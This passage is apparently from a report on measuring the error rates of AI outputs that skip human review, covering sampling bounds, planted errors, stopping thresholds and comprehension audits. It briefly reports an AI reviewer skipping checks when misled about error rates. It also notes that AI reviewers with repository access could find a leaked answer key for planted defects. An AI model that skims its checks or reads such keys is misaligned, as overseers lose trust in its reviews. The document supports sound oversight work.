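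Results from silent trials can also help choose settings, as in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, where radiologists couldn't see the AI's output during the evaluation. But there is no agreed way to run these trials. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found that researchers differ greatly in how they run them and what they measure. Silent trials also can't show how people will behave once they know that nobody will review their work.

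When a team uses trial data to choose a threshold, an unsafe one may look safe by chance. If the team tries 20 unsafe thresholds and each has an independent 5% chance of looking safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) corrects for this in workflows where one AI model answers a question, another scores the answer, and the first may try again. Experts judge a pilot set of the answers that would have gone out without review. A rule for skipping review qualifies only if the experts find so few errors that the result would be unlikely if the true error rate were at the highest tolerable level. The evidence must be stronger when more rules are compared.

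With a limit of 5% wrong answers and a 5% chance of approving an unsafe rule, a single rule needs 59 correct answers in a row to qualify. If 20 rules share that 5% chance equally, the first to qualify needs 117. This method limits the error rate among the outputs that skip review, whereas the conformal method described earlier limits errors as a share of all outputs.

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports. As expert judgements accumulated, the share of questions that the AI could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of those answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores from the checking model either exceeded the 5% error limit or let at most 1.3% of the work skip review. Cho and Sun also prove that running the AI more often can't replace expert judgements. The number of judgements needed grows with the inverse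 square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit, so halving the gap takes about four times as many judgements.

### Sampling the outputs that skip review

Once the tiers are in use, software should still send a random share of low-tier outputs to full review. If reviewers pick the sample themselves, the error rate they find doesn't apply to the outputs they left out.

Often the sample contains no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

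**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The paper examined published series of keyhole operations, none of which included a major blood-vessel injury in which a patient lost a limb or died. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% for the largest series and 12% for the smallest.

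| Clean outputs in the sample | Error rate ruled out, at 95% confidence | Hours of checking at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 5% | 6 |
| 300 | Above 1% | 30 |
| 600 | Above 0.5% | 60 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 300 |

Small samples provide very little information about rare errors. Suppose 10,000 outputs skip review and 0.2% of them, or 20, are wrong. A random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none of the 20. If that happened, the team would know only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%, which allows for up to 150 errors. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20, the team would have to sample about 1,400 outputs, which would take 140 hours.

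The more errors a sample contains, the larger it has to be to rule out a given error rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests automated control policies, calculates that ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence takes about 600 outputs with no errors, 950 with one and 1,260 with two. A team should fix the sample size beforehand. If it checks 600 outputs and adds 350 more whenever it finds one error, its chance of passing a system with a true error rate of 0.5% rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

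These figures hold only if the people who check the sample catch every error. If they catch 60%, finding no errors in 600 outputs rules out only error rates above 0.83%. Ruling out rates above 0.5% takes 1,000 outputs with no detected errors.

**The upper bound on Vercel's revert rate depends on the formula used.** None of its 671 unreviewed pull requests were reverted, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.45%. Vercel reports 0.6%, from a two-sided Wilson interval. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, even though a rate can't be below zero, so its upper limit is a 97.5% bound. That raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 3.7, which gives a limit of 0.55%. Wilson's method is an approximation that gives 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 0.57%, which rounds to 0.6%. Both 0.45% and 0.6% are legitimate, but a team that compares its results with a threshold should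 use one method consistently.

The textbook confidence interval, which is the observed error rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless here because it runs from 0% to 0% when the sample contains no errors. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing how reliably AI agents operate networks, uses Wilson or exact intervals for this reason.

An upper bound is a worst case, and using it as the expected error rate can lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that this caution may backfire, and recommend starting from what is already known. At an error rate of 0.5%, the $6 check from the break-even example is worthwhile if an error would cost more than $2,000. If records of similar work suggest a rate closer to 0.1%, the error would have to cost more than $10,000, and a manager who used the bound would pay for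 many checks that cost more than they save.

A team may want to sample risky kinds of output more heavily, but it then has to weight the results by the size of each category. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) rechecked 90 of 1,400 labels on which two rounds of AI review had agreed, sampling more heavily from the categories where the AI had reported a problem. Two of the 90 labels (2.2%) were wrong. Weighting lowered the estimated error rate to 0.85%, or about 12 of the 1,400 labels. All 40 labels sampled from the category with no reported problem were correct. The researchers rightly don't treat that category's error rate as zero, since 40 correct labels rule out only a rate above about 7%.

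Spreading the sample over time helps a team quickly notice faults that affect many outputs. If the team checks 20 random outputs a day and a model update corrupts one output in ten, the first day's sample has an 88% chance of containing at least one corrupted output. At that rate, reaching a sample of 600 would take six working weeks, and the count restarts with each new model version.

### Planting known errors

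A team can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch by planting errors and counting how many they find. The dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to 1,053 testers were planted errors of this kind. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. A small test leaves doubt even when every error is caught. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor caught all 12 planted defects, and the interval still ran from 75.8% to 100%.

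The detection rate can also be used to estimate the number of real errors. If reviewers caught 80% of planted errors and found 16 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, so about four escaped. This works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found that AI reviewers generally caught more of the errors when they were more blatant. Detection also varied by type of error. One system caught 53% of the wrong numbers in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the faulty citations, so its overall rate of 41% would overstate how well it catches faulty citations.

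Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A test that only inserts wrong figures would miss this weakness. It isn't known how closely the 100 errors resemble those in real papers. An organisation can make its own test more realistic by taking errors that its checks previously missed and planting them in new outputs.

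Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are, because people find more errors when errors are common. If 0.2% of outputs contain real errors, planting errors in another 1% makes errors six times as common. The team could plant fewer, but at one a week it would take almost a year to plant 50.

Reviewers must not be able to find the answer key to the planted errors. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes a trial with 43 planted defects and a key that was meant to be secret. A misconfigured file setting had exposed the key, and anyone could have reconstructed it from the public program that generated the defects. The researchers withdrew their claim that the test was blind. Such leaks are more likely when AI reviewers can search a whole repository. Software must also remove every planted error before the output takes effect, whether or not a reviewer caught it.

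### Tracing escaped errors back to their tier

When an error is found after release, the team should record which tier the output was in, which checks it had passed, how long the error went unnoticed and what harm it caused. The team can then calculate the rate of these errors for each tier. Three such errors among 10,000 low-tier outputs are a good result, while three among 500 high-tier outputs suggest that the reviews aren't working.

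Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, discuss a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues for AI developers to analyse how much human and automated review each defect had received. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such figures lag. Recent work looks cleaner than it is because its errors have had less time to surface. If only 30% of errors come to light within a month, last month's outputs will seem to have less than a third of their real errors. A fair comparison allows each month's outputs the same amount of time for errors to surface.

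Reports of escaped errors also undercount errors in the low tier, where nobody checks the outputs. The random sample can show by how much. If the estimate from the sample is 20 errors in 10,000 outputs and customers have reported four, then only about one error in five is reported.

### Setting the stopping thresholds

Before a team reduces review, it should decide what result would bring full review back, because once it has saved hundreds of hours it will find reasons to excuse a bad result. Vercel set a limit in advance, but the limit was lenient and based on all its pull requests. The limit for a low-risk tier should be based on what the silent trial found in that tier.

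Suppose a team can tolerate an error rate of up to 0.5% and checks 600 random outputs each quarter. It could restore full review after finding two errors or after finding four. The table shows how often each rule would trigger full review.

| True error rate | Chance of stopping, two errors | Chance of stopping, four errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 34% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 35% |
| 1% | 98% | 85% |

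The stricter rule would stop an acceptable system about once every three quarters. The looser rule would miss a system with twice the tolerable error rate about one time in seven. Which is better depends on whether a needless return to full review would be worse than another quarter at the higher error rate. A single error that could do serious harm should be enough to suspend the tier.

The break-even rule gives an error rate below which a check can be dropped, and Lijo calculates one in minutes instead of money. If it takes an average of five minutes to find an error that is there, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with it later if nobody catches it, checking is no longer worthwhile when the error rate is below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low requires checking 352 drafts and finding no errors.

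### What the usual measures miss

Most organisations track reverts, incidents, approval rates or time saved, because their software already records them. Each needs a second measure beside it.

| Measure | What it misses | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Faults that nobody noticed or that people fixed another way | A random sample under full review |
| Incidents | Errors that do harm quietly, such as a slightly wrong bill | Time until discovery for each escaped error |
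| Approval rate | Whether the reviewer looked | Planted errors |
| Time saved | Errors let through, and other people's time | An audit of finished work, and recipients' hours |

Approval rates are the least informative, since careful and careless reviewers alike approve nearly everything when errors are rare.

Time saved can be misleading, since the easiest way to save time is to stop checking. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI for a report that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft after reading it and finishes in six. The second analyst has saved 28 more minutes but passed on two errors, so the shortcut is worthwhile only if each error takes up less than 14 minutes of someone's time. Lijo suggests reporting this break-even figure alongside the time saved. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task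 and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks is worthwhile if each error takes up less than 600 minutes.

Lijo also tested how misplaced trust affects checking, with an AI model as the reviewer. When the prompt understated the drafts' error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none. Measured by review time alone, this would have looked like an improvement. The experiment used only one model and doesn't show what people would do.

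These figures rarely include the people who receive the errors. *AI Debt* proposes rights for people who receive unverified AI work, and registers of that work similar to the lists software teams keep of code they need to fix. A simpler start would be to ask a random sample of recipients how many minutes they spent correcting or querying each output.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers reported that colleagues who write code with AI submit more and larger pull requests and sometimes take too little responsibility for them, which leads to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help review code didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

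Review also teaches people how a system works, which error counts don't measure. In the same survey, 50% agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. A company may see no rise in errors for a year and still end up with fewer people who can diagnose a serious one.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a way to measure this loss directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of work at an AI developer, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting of about 90 minutes, at short notice, and ask how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The people questioned may use AI to find and display files but not to answer.

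At least one person must understand each important aspect in depth, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Individuals face no penalty, so they have less reason to bluff.

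Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example in which a team lead says that software excludes unfinished test runs from a ranking. When an auditor asks to see where the code does this, it turns out to fill in the missing results with typical values instead, so an unfinished run could rank first. Every pull request had passed review, and every automated test had succeeded.

As with other samples, the number of audits needed depends on the failure rate. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A proposed pilot of at least 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours of staff time, so the method suits a few critical projects and not everyday output.

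Bodkin and colleagues support their case with data from 2,135 public code repositories run by AI developers. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the share of pull requests with a human review stayed close to 80% among those with no detected AI use. But human comments per thousand lines of code in those reviews fell by 54%. For pull requests with detected AI use, the comment rate was 64% below the early-2024 level. Among accounts that merge hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the share with a human review fell from about half to 20%.

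These declines are smaller than they look. Pull requests grew longer, and where no AI use was detected, comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10 by the published totals. In repositories active throughout the period, people still reviewed 44% of pull requests from the high-volume accounts in June 2026, so most of the fall to 20% came from other repositories. The detection method also misses much AI use. The data suggest reviewers pay less attention to each line, but they don't show whether more errors got through or whether people understand the code less well.

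Nobody has yet run a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to expose what they didn't know. A company can't test the audit by planting gaps in staff's understanding, as it could test an error check by planting errors. It could instead follow the audited projects for a year and compare how many errors got through in those that passed the audit and those that didn't.
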